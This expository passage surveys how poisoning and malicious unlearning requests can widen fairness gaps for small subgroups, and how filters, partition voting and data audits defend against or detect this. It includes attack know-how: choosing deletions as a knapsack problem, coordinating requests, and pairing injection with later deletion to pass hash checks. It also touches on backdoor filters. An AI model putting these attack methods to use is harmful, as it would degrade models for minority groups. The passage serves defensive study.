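An attacker may also ask the owner to unlearn part of a record, such as a sensitive detail. Qian and colleagues model this as a small change to the record's features, and these requests also widened gaps. Requests designed for logistic regression on OULAD gave ratios of 1.14 and 1.19 when used against the two neural networks, so an attacker may not need to know the owner's model. The accuracy figures for this version of the attack are doubtful, because several are identical for OULAD and xAPI-Edu-Data, down to the standard errors.

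### Emptying subgroups as a knapsack problem

A gradient search may miss the most harmful set of deletions. Cianfarani and Cohen describe that set exactly in a simplified setting. As in Feldman's model, the population consists of many subgroups. Members of a subgroup are identical and share a label, and knowing one subgroup's label doesn't help predict another's. The number of training examples from each subgroup varies randomly around an average proportional to its share of the population.

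The best possible learner memorises the label of every subgroup in its training set and guesses for the rest. Because a single example is enough to learn a subgroup's label, deletions have no effect until the last example goes. The error on that subgroup then jumps from 0 to 50%. If $p_i$ is subgroup $i$'s share of the population, overall error rises by

$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{emptied}} p_i$$

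An attacker who wants to raise overall error as much as possible with $k$ deletions has to choose which subgroups to remove entirely from the training data. This is the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items whose total weight stays within a limit. Each subgroup is an item, its weight is its number of training examples, its value is its share of the population, and the weight limit is $k$.

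Suppose the attacker can delete 10 of these 21 examples:

| Subgroup | Share of population | Training examples | Rise in overall error if emptied |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 6 | 17.5 points |
| B | 25% | 5 | 12.5 points |
| C | 25% | 5 | 12.5 points |
| D | 15% | 5 | 7.5 points |

Emptying subgroups B and C uses all ten deletions and raises the error by 25 points. This does more damage than emptying A, even though A is the most damaging single subgroup to empty, both in total and per deletion. Emptying A uses six deletions, and the remaining four are too few to empty another subgroup. Ten random deletions would raise the error by only about 0.5 points on average, because they would rarely remove every example of any subgroup.

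An attacker who only wants to harm subgroup D doesn't face this choice. Deleting all five of its examples causes 50 points of target damage and no collateral damage, while deleting only four has no effect. Members of real subgroups usually differ from one another, so deleting only some of a subgroup's examples can still harm it.

### What coordination and feedback add

Cianfarani and Cohen compare people who decide separately with people who coordinate. Participants in a medical study, for example, may not know who else took part, so each can consider only their own record and the model's behaviour. Members of an authors' guild could pool their information and vote to withdraw together. In the mathematical model, coordinated requesters know how many training examples each subgroup has, while separate requesters know only the expected numbers.

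Requesters can succeed more often by coordinating. Suppose two subgroups each make up half of a large population. Each has about $N/2$ training examples, and the requesters can delete exactly $N/2$. Each subgroup has about a one-half chance of being small enough to delete entirely. Requesters who decide separately have to guess which subgroup to attack, so they succeed half the time. Coordinated requesters pick the smaller subgroup and fail only if both are too large, so they succeed three-quarters of the time.

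Success raises the overall error by 25 points. The average rise is therefore 12.5 points for separate requesters and 18.75 for coordinated ones, a ratio of 3/2. The example approaches this ratio as $N$ grows. Other cases might give coordinated requesters a larger advantage, and Cianfarani and Cohen leave open how large it can be.

Requesters may also be adaptive, meaning they watch how the model changes before choosing their next request. Accuracy falls when a subgroup's last example is deleted, so a requester acting separately learns how many deletions that took and can plan the rest accordingly. In one example with three subgroups, this increased the damage by about 6%. If the owner retrains the model, coordinated requesters who know the whole data set gain nothing from watching, because they can work out the best list of deletions in advance.

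Cianfarani and Cohen trained an image classifier on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images. They deleted 9,000 of them in batches of 1,000 and retrained the model after each batch. In one strategy, they ordered the images by Shapley value, which is the average amount an image improves accuracy when added to many different training sets. Exact values would have taken too long to compute, so they used a nearest-neighbour approximation.

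The original model's accuracy was about 88%. After 9,000 random deletions, accuracy averaged 83.2% over four runs. Deleting images in order of Shapley value, highest first, reduced it to 81.6%. An adaptive version, which recalculated the values as deletions proceeded, reduced it to 62.7%.

This large gain from adapting is consistent with the theory, because the theory concerns the best possible list of deletions and Shapley ordering can be far from the best. Suppose subgroup a is a third of the population and has one training example, while subgroup b is two-thirds and has two. The two examples from b share the credit for b's accuracy, so all three examples have the same Shapley value, 1/6. An attacker limited to one deletion can do harm only by removing the example from a, but Shapley ordering puts that example first just one time in three. Recalculating the values corrects some of these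 mistakes, much as repeated refitting did in Huang and colleagues' greedy search. Requesters who had the whole data set could recalculate the values themselves and submit the full list at once.

A version of the attack for separate requesters estimated each image's value using other images of the same kind instead of the actual training set. It did less damage than random deletion, and Cianfarani and Cohen attribute this to noise in the estimates.

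These figures are for overall accuracy, so they don't show whether the errors fell mainly on particular classes or clusters. Any owner would also notice a drop of 25 points. To target a subgroup, the attacker could calculate Shapley values from the subgroup's accuracy instead, but this experiment doesn't show how well that would work. The experiment also deleted 36% of the training set, far more than most groups of data subjects could withdraw.

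The damage also depended on the unlearning method. Results were broadly similar when the owner fine-tuned the original model with random labels on the deleted images. With SCRUB, which trains a new model to imitate the old one except on the deleted images, accuracy fell only slightly or not at all. SCRUB may resist these attacks better, or the new model may still be using what was learned from the deleted images.

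### Keeping a model fair after deletions

Standard unlearning methods often rely on a training loss with a separate term for each example, so that unlearning an example means cancelling its term. This doesn't work for a model trained with a fairness penalty that compares people with one another. Oesterling and colleagues' method adds a multiple of this penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\left( \frac{1}{n_a n_b} \sum_{i \in a} \sum_{j \in b} \mathbb{1}[y_i = y_j]\,(s_i - s_j) \right)^2$$

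Here $s_i$ is the model's score for person $i$, $n_a$ and $n_b$ are the sizes of the two groups, and $\mathbb{1}[y_i = y_j]$ is 1 if people $i$ and $j$ had the same outcome and 0 otherwise. Qian and colleagues' attacker tries to maximise a very similar quantity. The penalty can miss some unfairness, because a higher average score for group a among people who repay can cancel a lower one among people who default.

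Deleting one person from group a also removes that person's comparisons with everyone in group b. Oesterling and colleagues therefore use an influence-style update with extra terms for the lost comparisons. They also add random noise to the training objective to mask the small remaining difference between the updated model and a retrained one.

The updated model is provably nearly as fair as one retrained with the same penalty, and the difference shrinks to zero as the data set grows. In tests with logistic regression, the method produced smaller fairness gaps than ordinary unlearning, whether the deletions came from the minority, the majority or both. It was also 2 to 20 times faster than retraining.

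The guarantee is only as good as retraining on the remaining data. If the deleted records contained the only evidence about a subgroup, a fairness penalty cannot recover it. When all minority-group records were deleted from UCI Adult, the method's gap varied widely between runs. The tests deleted records at random within each group, so they did not measure how well the method would resist an attacker who selects the records that widen the gap most.

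Liu and colleagues developed a similar defence for graph data. Their method divides the graph into shards and, after a deletion, retrains the affected models with a penalty on the demographic parity gap. It also penalises the gap in the combined predictions, because these can be unfair even when each model is fair on its own shard. The table shows results on German credit data after they deleted 10% of the people and connections.

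| Method | Demographic parity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 32.7 points | 67.2% |
| Retraining with a fairness penalty | 4.3 points | 67.1% |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 2.1 points | 66.8% |

Most of the improvement came from adding a fairness penalty, which an owner able to retrain the model could include without using a special unlearning method.

### Replacing examples and checking requests

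Jasiorski and colleagues propose "healing", in which the model's owner keeps a reserve of spare examples. When someone requests a deletion, the owner finds the spare example most similar to the deleted one and briefly retrains the model with it. In the digit experiment, healing restored accuracy from about 84% to 99.0%. But brief retraining on the remaining data alone worked almost as well in many of their tests, so the spare examples may contribute little to the recovery.

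In a harder test, an approximate update after 25 especially damaging deletions left the digit model with 11.7% accuracy. After one pass through the data, adding similar spare examples raised accuracy to 74.7%, and adding random ones raised it to 65.7%. After five passes, the random examples did better, reaching 92.7% compared with 87.7% for the similar ones.

Healing would be hardest to use for the subgroups that need it most. Jasiorski and colleagues held back 30% of the training data as a reserve. Doing the same for a subgroup with 40 examples would leave only 28 for the original training. If most of the subgroup's members withdrew, their reserved examples might have to be deleted too. Healing also conflicts with one purpose of unlearning, because it restores much of what the model had learned from the deleted example.

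Owners can at least check that each deletion request refers to an example in the training set. Under full retraining, a request to delete an example that was never in the set changes nothing. But an approximate update calculates a gradient for whatever example it receives, so an attacker could invent an example that pushes the model in a harmful direction. Jasiorski and colleagues mention blocking such requests by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from each record.

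This check doesn't stop an attacker who combines injection with deletion. The attacker can add harmful examples along with others that cancel their effect, and later ask the owner to delete the second group. These requests pass the check because the examples are in the training set.

### Deleting examples to reduce bias

Model owners can use the same kind of calculation to narrow a fairness gap. Bhatt and colleagues trained fairer models on real data by removing the examples whose influence widened the gap the most. They recommend looking for removals that have little effect on accuracy or other measures.

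The owner should then retrain the model and check each group's results separately. The removals may have narrowed the gap between groups by worsening results for the better-off group, or they may have included correct records of unusual people.

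## Detecting injected examples and the cost to small groups

A model's owner can also try to remove injected examples before or during training. Most filters look for unusual examples. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning, gives the reasoning: an injected example has to differ from the rest of the training data to change the model. However, genuine examples from a small group often differ from the rest too.

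### How the filters work

One simple filter measures how far each example lies from the average of all examples with the same label, and discards the farthest. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) mentions a threshold that removes 30% of the data. If a group makes up 5% of the data and has unusual inputs, that threshold could remove all its examples.

The defender gives TRIM an estimate $m$ of the number of injected examples. TRIM trains a model on all $n$ examples, calculates each example's training loss, and retrains on the $n-m$ examples with the lowest losses. It then recalculates the losses of all $n$ examples and repeats until the selection stops changing.

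SEVER uses gradients to detect injected examples. At the fitted parameters, the gradients of all the training examples add up to zero. A few injected examples that have moved the model therefore tend to have large gradients in a shared direction, balanced by many small gradients from the other examples. SEVER finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, removes the examples that lie farthest along it, and refits the model.

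Activation clustering and spectral signatures, two methods designed to find backdoors, both examine a trained network's representations of the examples with a given label. Activation clustering splits these representations into two clusters and treats the smaller one as suspicious. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the representations vary most and removes the examples farthest from the average in that direction.

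### Tests against subgroup attacks

Jagielski and colleagues tested all four filters against their own attacks. They gave TRIM and SEVER the exact number of injected examples, which a real defender would not know. The table shows target damage to the small face model in percentage points, averaged over four of the worst-hit clusters at each poisoning rate.

| Poisoning rate | No filter | TRIM | SEVER |
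|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.0 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 19.0 | 13.8 | 9.3 |
| 2 | 33.0 | 12.3 | 17.5 |

TRIM reduced the damage in nine of these twelve cases and SEVER in eleven, and each more than halved the average damage. But the results varied widely. At a rate of 2, TRIM cut the damage in one cluster from 48 points to −2, while in another the damage rose from 24 to 26. These averages probably overstate how well both filters work, because they cover only clusters with high damage before filtering, and some of that damage was probably due to chance. On film reviews, TRIM did not help the small model and reduced damage to the large one by only about 8 points.

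TRIM can also make an attack worse. Suppose a subgroup has 100 genuine examples, all labelled positive, and the model predicts whichever label is more common in the subgroup. If the attacker injects 50 negatives, the model still predicts "positive", so the negatives have the highest losses and TRIM removes them. If the attacker injects 200, the model predicts "negative", so the genuine examples have the highest losses and TRIM removes all 100 of them, along with 100 other examples. Jagielski and colleagues produced this failure with logistic regression on artificial data, where 30 injected points outnumbered a subgroup's 20 genuine ones. The face model did not follow this pattern consistently, since TRIM reduced the attack's damage most at a rate of 2, or two injected examples for each genuine one. Correctly labelled images from outside the cluster may have kept the losses on the injected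 examples high.

Activation clustering and spectral signatures did worse:

| Data and filter | Injected examples caught | Training set removed | Target damage before | Target damage after | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2 | 18.8 | 3.8 |
| Faces, spectral signatures | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2 | 29.0 | 1.5 |
| Film reviews, activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6 | 47.7 | 1.3 |
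| Film reviews, spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6 | 51.7 | 0.6 |

On the faces, activation clustering discarded about 1,800 images to catch about 40 injected ones. Jagielski and colleagues attribute the remaining damage to this loss of training data. On the film reviews, spectral signatures caught fewer of the injected examples than deleting 15% of the data at random would have on average. Activation clustering did somewhat better than chance but missed more than half of the injected reviews. If it removed the subgroup's genuine reviews at the same rate as the rest of the data, the remaining false labels still outnumbered the correct ones by about 1.6 to 1.

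These four results cover only two clusters, the worst-hit one in each data set, so they don't show how the filters perform on typical subgroups. The face cluster probably had about 35 test images, so a change from 22.2 to 18.8 points would be about one image, and a change from 22.2 to 29.0 would be two or three. The results are good evidence that these filters can fail, but weak evidence that filtering with spectral signatures makes the damage worse.

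### Genuine examples that look like an attack

*Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how many genuine minority examples the filter EPIc removes. EPIc repeatedly drops examples whose gradients are isolated from the others during training. The paper tested it on two data sets, Waterbirds and CelebA. Waterbirds shows land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds, and its rarest group, water birds on land, makes up about 1% of the images. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to recognise blond hair. Blond men make up 0.9% of its images.

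EPIc removed nearly all the injected examples, but it also removed most of the rarest group, at a similar rate. It removed far fewer examples from the large groups. To measure the effect on accuracy, the researchers compared ordinary EPIc with a version that could not remove minority examples. The table shows accuracy on whichever group the model classified worst, averaged over three runs.

| Data and attack | Minority examples protected | Ordinary EPIc | Overall accuracy with ordinary EPIc |
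|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, backdoor | 59.0% | 55.8% | 95.0% |
| Waterbirds, subgroup attack | 59.1% | 55.3% | 94.2% |
| Waterbirds, attack on single images | 50.2% | 43.5% | 94.6% |
| 10% sample of CelebA, backdoor | 54.8% | 40.5% | 94.0% |

Overall accuracy was at most 1.2 points lower with ordinary EPIc than with the protected version, so an owner who checked only that figure would miss the harm. The differences on Waterbirds are no larger than the variation between runs, but the 14-point difference on CelebA is clearer. That difference shrank to 9 points with 20% of CelebA, 4 with half, and 2 with the full data set. Blond men made up the same share of the data each time, but their number rose from about 150 to about 1,500. The filter may be less likely to classify a group's examples as isolated when there are more of them.

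Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found similar harm in federated learning, where the defender screens participants' model updates instead of their data. Replacing the average of the updates with their median lowered accuracy on the worst-off group by 23.7 points but barely changed overall accuracy.

Methods that try to help minorities can make the opposite mistake and give injected examples more weight. Just Train Twice, for example, trains a first model, finds the training examples that model misclassifies, and repeats them many times when training a second model. On Waterbirds, it picked out about 95% of the rarest group but also 98% of the injected examples. In an attack on one of the larger groups in CelebA, mislabelled examples made up 2% of the training set. Accuracy on that group fell by 0.3% with ordinary training and by 46.8% with Just Train Twice.

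Another experiment combined the two methods, using EPIc to stop Just Train Twice from repeating suspicious examples. Reducing a backdoor's success rate below 1% then lowered accuracy on the worst-off group by more than 35 points.

An example's loss is a poor guide to whether a training method should repeat or remove it. Suppose that in a task with two labels, a model gives the correct label an average probability of $p$ for some group. If an attacker injects copies of the group's examples with flipped labels, the model gives those labels an average probability of $1-p$. For an easy group with $p = 0.95$, this is 0.05, so the flipped copies usually have much higher losses than genuine examples from any group. A method that repeats high-loss examples will then repeat the injected ones, as Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues prove under some assumptions. A filter could use the same difference to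 remove them if it removed the right number of examples. But for a hard group with $p = 0.55$, the flipped copies have an average probability of 0.45, and their losses overlap heavily with those of the group's genuine examples. Small groups take the fewest injected examples to attack, and they are often hard in this sense, which makes injected examples hardest to filter out by loss.

Comparing examples only with others from the same group should reduce this problem. *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022) looks for outliers separately within each combination of group and label. It removes a suspicious set from one combination at a time, retrains the model, and checks the result on clean validation data. This requires group labels as well as the clean data, and a small random sample of clean examples may include nobody from a rare group.

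Adding a fairness method after filtering does not reliably repair the harm. *FR-Train* (2020) cleaned poisoned data before applying three existing fairness methods and found that cleaning did not always improve accuracy or fairness and sometimes lowered them.

More recent filters are more precise. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) screens pairs of images and text before training. It checks, for example, whether pairs with similar images also have similar text, and how often a phrase recurs across the data. It looks for pairs that look suspicious on several such measures, partly because rare genuine examples can also get an extreme score on one. Across 19 attack set-ups, it removed an average of 98.4% of poisoned examples and 5.4% of clean ones. It also removed some examples from data sets that contained no poison.

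Losing an average of 5.4% of the data could still mean losing every example from a group that makes up 5% of it. The attacks were also backdoors and other targeted attacks, which repeat an association that clean data lack. The filter might not work as well on mislabelled members of a subgroup, because their inputs are ordinary. Stronger attacks have defeated common filters for both classifiers (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*) and language models (*Phantom Transfer*, 2026).

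### When the data cannot show which labels are genuine

For some learners, no automatic filter can solve the problem. Jagielski and colleagues' theorem about learners that pick each subgroup's majority label also limits how large an attack has to be. If $n$ training examples fall into $k$ subgroups, the smallest subgroup has at most $n/k$ examples, and the attacker needs to inject only one copy of each example in it, with the label flipped. With 10,000 examples and 100 subgroups, that is 100 injected examples, or 1% of the original training set, and fewer if the subgroups differ in size.

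Suppose the smallest subgroup has 100 genuine positive examples and an attacker injects 100 negative ones. The training set would look the same if the negatives were genuine and the positives injected, so a filter that uses only the training set cannot tell which examples were injected.

The theorem assumes that the subgroups do not overlap, that the learner can tell which subgroup each example belongs to, and that examples from one subgroup give no information about another's label. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and some other models fit this description. Feldman suggested, based on some experiments, that neural networks do too.

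Jagielski and colleagues give two reasons why the theorem may not apply in practice. The first is that real models may not make one decision for a whole subgroup. In their experiments, some subgroups were hard to attack, and none fell to zero accuracy. A model that also learns from similar people outside the subgroup has evidence that the theorem assumes it lacks.

Second, the theorem covers only automatic defences. People could check the labels of a diverse validation set and use it to discover an attack. In the example with 100 positives and 100 negatives, a few reliably labelled cases would show which labels were false. However, the defender would need to know which subgroups to include, and the attacker can choose one that nobody has thought to check.

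### Unfairness without a loss of accuracy

Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) prove a different limit in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, which applies to every learning algorithm. In their setting, each training example is selected at random with probability $\alpha$, and the attacker can replace the selected examples with anything. The attacker knows the clean data, the population and the learning algorithm. The smaller group makes up a share $P_0$ of the population.

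They show that for any learner, there are situations in which the attacker can do the following with a probability of at least one half. The learner returns a model that is as accurate as any available to it, but its demographic parity gap is larger than that of another equally accurate model by at least

$$\min\left(\frac{\alpha}{2P_0},\, 1\right)$$

If the attacker controls 1% of the data, this extra gap is 5 percentage points when the smaller group makes up 10% of the population, 25 points when it makes up 2%, and 100 points when it makes up 0.5%. Collecting more data does not help if the attacker still controls the same share.

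Suppose a lender has to choose between two models that differ only on two rare kinds of applicant. Each model approves one kind and rejects the other, and both kinds are equally likely to repay, so the models are equally accurate. Which model is fairer depends on which kind of applicant belongs mostly to the minority. An attacker who adds enough false records can make both kinds look equally mixed, so the lender cannot tell which model is fairer. Konstantinov and Lampert use a similar approach in their proofs, constructing two populations that look identical after tampering but require different models.

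A related theorem covers the gap in true positive rates, where the important quantity is the share of people who both belong to the smaller group and have a positive label. A group of moderate size can therefore be vulnerable if it has few positive cases.

These worst-case results show that such situations exist, not that they are common, and they depend on which models the learner can choose from. For example, a learner that can choose a model that gives everyone the same answer can always make the gap zero, though usually with a large loss of accuracy. Konstantinov and Lampert also describe learners that, given enough data, keep the extra unfairness roughly proportional to $\alpha/P_0$ at worst. This limit can be useful when the group is large and the amount of poison is small.

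### Guarantees from voting on separate partitions

Some defences keep suspicious examples but limit how much any one example can affect the model's predictions. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) trains separate classifiers on $q$ partitions of the training set and combines their predictions by vote, much as SISA does for unlearning. A hash of each example determines its partition, so adding or removing other examples doesn't move it to a different one.

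Adding or deleting one example changes only one partition, so it changes at most one vote. With two labels, let $v_1$ be the number of votes for the winner and $v_2$ the number for the other label. The prediction is certain to stay the same after any combination of additions and deletions up to

$$\left\lfloor \frac{v_1 - v_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $t$ is 1 if the other label would win a tie and 0 if not, and the brackets mean rounding down. If the vote is 36 to 14, the attacker can make ten changes, and the result will be no closer than 26 to 24. Flipping a label in place counts as two changes. The guarantee holds whatever the injected examples look like. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it covers attacks without a trigger, as subgroup attacks are.

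Using more partitions can, in principle, guarantee predictions against more changes to the training set, but it leaves each classifier with less data. The last column shows the largest number of changes for which at least half of the test images were still classified correctly and had predictions guaranteed not to change.

| Data set | Partitions | Accuracy without an attack | Changes tolerated |
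|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (60,000 images) | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 images) | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |

If the attacker can only flip labels, all the classifiers can share representations learned from the unlabelled images. On CIFAR-10, a version of the method that does this with 1,000 partitions tolerated 392 flips and had 89.0% accuracy. This version gives no guarantee against added or deleted images.

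Partitioning can reduce accuracy on small subgroups. If a subgroup has 100 examples and the hash spreads them randomly over 250 partitions, about two-thirds of the partitions will contain none of them. Most of the votes on the subgroup's members will then come from classifiers trained entirely on people outside the subgroup. If the subgroup follows its own pattern, the ensemble may misclassify its members even without an attack, and the guarantee may only ensure that a wrong prediction stays the same under attack.

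Using fewer partitions does not solve this. With $q$ partitions, the guarantee covers at most $q/2$ changes, so protecting a subgroup of $m$ examples against $m$ injected ones requires at least $2m$ partitions. The subgroup's examples can fall in at most $m$ of these, so at least half the classifiers are trained on none of them. The guarantee would also cover deleting all $m$ examples, so the ensemble would make the same prediction if the subgroup had never been in the data. Guarantees this large are therefore possible only for subgroups whose labels the ensemble can learn from other people, and those subgroups are usually less vulnerable.

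Levine and Feizi's figures are averages over all test images, so they don't show how well the ensemble protects small groups. They are also calculated as if the attacker could choose a new set of changes for every test image. A subgroup attack has to harm many people with the same changes, so the ensemble may resist it better than the figures suggest.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if an accurate prediction needs at least $n_0$ clean examples, a training set of $N$ examples can tolerate only about $N/n_0$ poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. If this is true, voting on partitions is close to the best possible defence when it uses the most data-efficient classifiers. Suppose there are 100 equally common subgroups, and examples from one are no help in classifying another. A learner then needs about 100 random examples to expect one from a given subgroup,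 so a training set of 10,000 can tolerate about 100 poisoned examples. Jagielski and colleagues' theorem involves an attack of the same size.

Recent work has made these guarantees more exact and extended them to other kinds of data. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates exactly how many label flips a prediction can withstand, whereas earlier methods gave only a lower bound. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies voting to graphs, where an attacker can also tamper with the connections between people. *Abstract Gradient Training* provides guarantees for the training process itself and suggests combining this with voting. None of these changes makes up for a lack of examples from a small subgroup.

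*Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) offers robustness guarantees against tampering with a particular group's data. The defender specifies the possible tampering, such as removing up to $m$ women's records or mislabeling up to 1% of women. Retraining on every possible version of the data is impractical even in the second case, since there are more than $10^{23}$ ways to choose 10 wrong labels among 1,000 women. The method instead calculates the range of values that each step of training could produce.

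Suppose one branch of a tree contains 80 positives and 20 negatives, and up to $m$ records might be missing from it. The true share of positives then lies between

$$\frac{80}{100+m} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{80+m}{100+m}$$

The lower limit stays above one half as long as fewer than 60 records are missing, so the prediction for that branch is "positive" whatever those records contained. The full method also accounts for ways the missing records could have changed the tree's branches. Its ranges can be wider than necessary, so a failure to certify a prediction does not prove that tampering could change it. Meyer and colleagues found that, on some data sets, the share of predictions they could certify differed between demographic groups.

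## Finding out what is missing from a data set

A filter can examine injected examples because they stay in the training set, but it cannot examine deleted ones, and every remaining record may be genuine and correctly labelled. An auditor can find a deletion only by comparing the data set with outside information about what it should contain.

In *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish completeness, which means that the required records and fields are present, from representativeness, which means that the data cover the target population and its subgroups. A list of records can be enough to check completeness, but checking representativeness requires knowledge of the population.

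### A combination that almost vanishes

Suppose a hospital agrees to supply 10,000 patient records, chosen at random from a large archive, to train a model that detects a disease. The employee who selects the records leaves out nearly all women under 40 with the disease and includes other patients instead. The table compares the supplied records with the numbers an auditor would expect based on a register of the hospital's patients.

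| Patients | Expected | Supplied | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 40, disease | 40 | 2 | −6.0 |
| Women under 40, no disease | 1,960 | 1,953 | −0.2 |
| Women 40 and over, disease | 460 | 455 | −0.2 |
| Women 40 and over, no disease | 2,540 | 2,530 | −0.2 |
| Men under 40, disease | 60 | 66 | 0.8 |
| Men under 40, no disease | 1,940 | 1,968 | 0.6 |
| Men 40 and over, disease | 640 | 652 | 0.5 |
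| Men 40 and over, no disease | 2,360 | 2,374 | 0.3 |

The data set has exactly 10,000 records. Women make up 49.4% of them instead of 50%, patients under 40 make up 39.9% instead of 40%, and patients with the disease make up 11.8% instead of 12%. Random selection often produces differences this large, so checking each attribute separately reveals nothing wrong. *humancompatible.detect* (2025), a paper on a software toolkit for finding bias, illustrates the same problem with data that look fair on each attribute alone but are biased for a combination of them.

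The last column applies a simple test to each combination. If the expected count is $E$ and the observed count is $O$, then

$$z = \frac{O - E}{\sqrt{E}}$$

Under random selection, a count has a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{E}$, so $z$ is rarely below −3. For young women with the disease, $z$ is −6. The chance of drawing two or fewer when 40 are expected is less than one in a trillion.

The test is weakest for the smallest groups. If random selection would yield four people from a group on average, it yields none about 2% of the time. In a table with 1,000 groups with this expected count, about 18 would be empty by chance, and an auditor could not tell them from groups that an attacker had removed.

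The counts also do not show how the women disappeared. If the employee had changed 38 labels from "disease" to "no disease", the count in the second row would have risen by 38, which is less than one standard deviation.

### Record lists and the source's own counts

The most precise way to find missing records is to use a list made before the deletion. The data's owner computes a hash of every record and digitally signs the list of hashes, so that any later change to the list is detectable. Comparing the list with a later version of the data identifies each missing record, even if the attacker added others to keep the total the same.

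Most missing records will have an innocent explanation, such as a deletion request or the removal of duplicates. The auditor can therefore compare deletion rates between subgroups. If routine cleaning removed 400 of 10,000 records, it would remove on average one or two of the 40 records of young women with the disease, so a loss of 38 would need explaining.

Correcting a typo changes a record's hash, so in a comparison of hashes the old version looks deleted and the new one looks added. Giving each record a permanent identifier avoids this and also exposes labels that someone has flipped in place.

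But you can't use a list to find anything that was left out before the list was made. In the hospital example, the women were never in the data set, so every version of the data set would match the list.

Counts from the source can reveal records omitted at this earlier stage. If the hospital provides counts from its archive of patients by sex, age and diagnosis, the auditor can calculate the expected numbers in the table and find the gap. A report that the hospital sent 10,000 records would not help, because 10,000 arrived. A breakdown prepared by the employee who skipped the women would not help either, because the employee could have counted only the records supplied.

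Counts also can't show whether a record has been replaced by another with the same sex, age and diagnosis. An attacker could replace unusual cases of the disease with typical ones from patients of the same sex and age without changing any count. A list of records made beforehand would reveal the substitution.

### Census and patient-register shares

A census or a national patient register gives the auditor figures that the supplier does not control. In *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025) propose a way to compare a data set with such a reference across every combination of attributes. Their measure is the largest difference in share for any subgroup $S$:

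$$\text{MSD} = \max_S\, |\mu(S) - \nu(S)|$$

Here $\mu(S)$ is the subgroup's share of the data set and $\nu(S)$ is its share of the reference. A subgroup can be defined by one attribute, such as women, or by several, such as women under 40 with the disease.

Checking every subgroup becomes impractical as the number of attributes grows. In tests on US census data, three attributes gave about 1,200 possible subgroups, and 14 gave more than five billion. Němeček and colleagues instead used an optimisation program to search for the combination that best distinguishes one data set from the other. It almost always found that combination within ten minutes.

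The measure can detect a large shift that affects only one combination, but it is poorly suited to small subgroups. In the hospital example, the missing young women account for a difference of 0.38 percentage points. The ordinary shortfall in women as a whole is 0.60 points, so the measure would return that instead. Němeček and colleagues allow other ways of measuring the difference. Dividing each difference by its standard deviation, as the count test does, would rank the missing young women first.

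They also prove how closely the measured value must reflect the true one. With $d$ yes-or-no attributes and $N$ records in the smaller of the two samples, the true discrepancy exceeds the measured one by at most

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d + \ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

with a probability of at least $1-2\delta$. For three attributes and 10,000 records, this margin is about 9 percentage points at 95% confidence. Even with a million records it is 0.9 points, more than twice the expected share of young women with the disease. The formula is a worst-case guarantee, and estimates in the experiments settled down with far fewer records, but it does not rule out the loss of a small subgroup.

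The reference may also be unsuitable. A census normally has no diagnoses, so it could reveal a shortage of young women but not of young women with the disease. A national register has diagnoses, but one hospital's patients may differ from the country's for legitimate reasons, such as an older local population. And if doctors often fail to diagnose the disease in young women, the register and the training set will both be missing those cases, so comparing them won't reveal the problem.

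### Coverage tests

An auditor without a reference population can still look for combinations of attribute values with too few examples to learn from. Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018) developed an efficient search for them in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*. The user chooses the attributes and a minimum count, and the search returns each combination below the minimum, unless a broader combination that contains it is also below. For example, if a data set has too few widowed Hispanic people, the search does not also list widowed Hispanic women.

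They suggest a minimum of about 30 examples, a statistical rule of thumb. In one of their tests, adding Hispanic women to the training data improved a model's accuracy on other Hispanic women, with smaller gains after about 40 examples. The test set contained only 20 women, so the result supports the rule only roughly.

Asudeh and colleagues applied the search to 6,889 people in COMPAS, the data set on rearrests, using sex, age, race and marital status. When they set the minimum at only 10 people, every value of each single attribute met it, but 65 combinations did not, including 19 that involved just two attributes. The data included only two widowed Hispanic people, and both had reoffended several times.

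A coverage test finds combinations of attributes with few or no examples, whatever the cause. With a minimum of 30 examples, it would flag the two young women with the disease in the hospital data, but only if the auditor included the diagnosis as an attribute. Asudeh and colleagues leave labels out of their search. Without the diagnosis, the test would count 1,955 women under 40 and report no problem.

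The test misses large losses from groups that stay above the minimum. An attacker could cut the number of men over 40 with the disease from 640 to 31, and the data set would still pass. *Explanatory Debiasing* (2025) describes a second measure that would help, the representation rate, which in its example compares the size of each category with that of the largest. Patients with mild, severe and moderate illness have rates of 1.00, 0.50 and 0.30. The 150 moderate cases fall below a minimum of 200. The rates imply 250 severe cases, which pass that minimum although there are half as many of them as mild cases. A low rate may just mean that a condition is rare.

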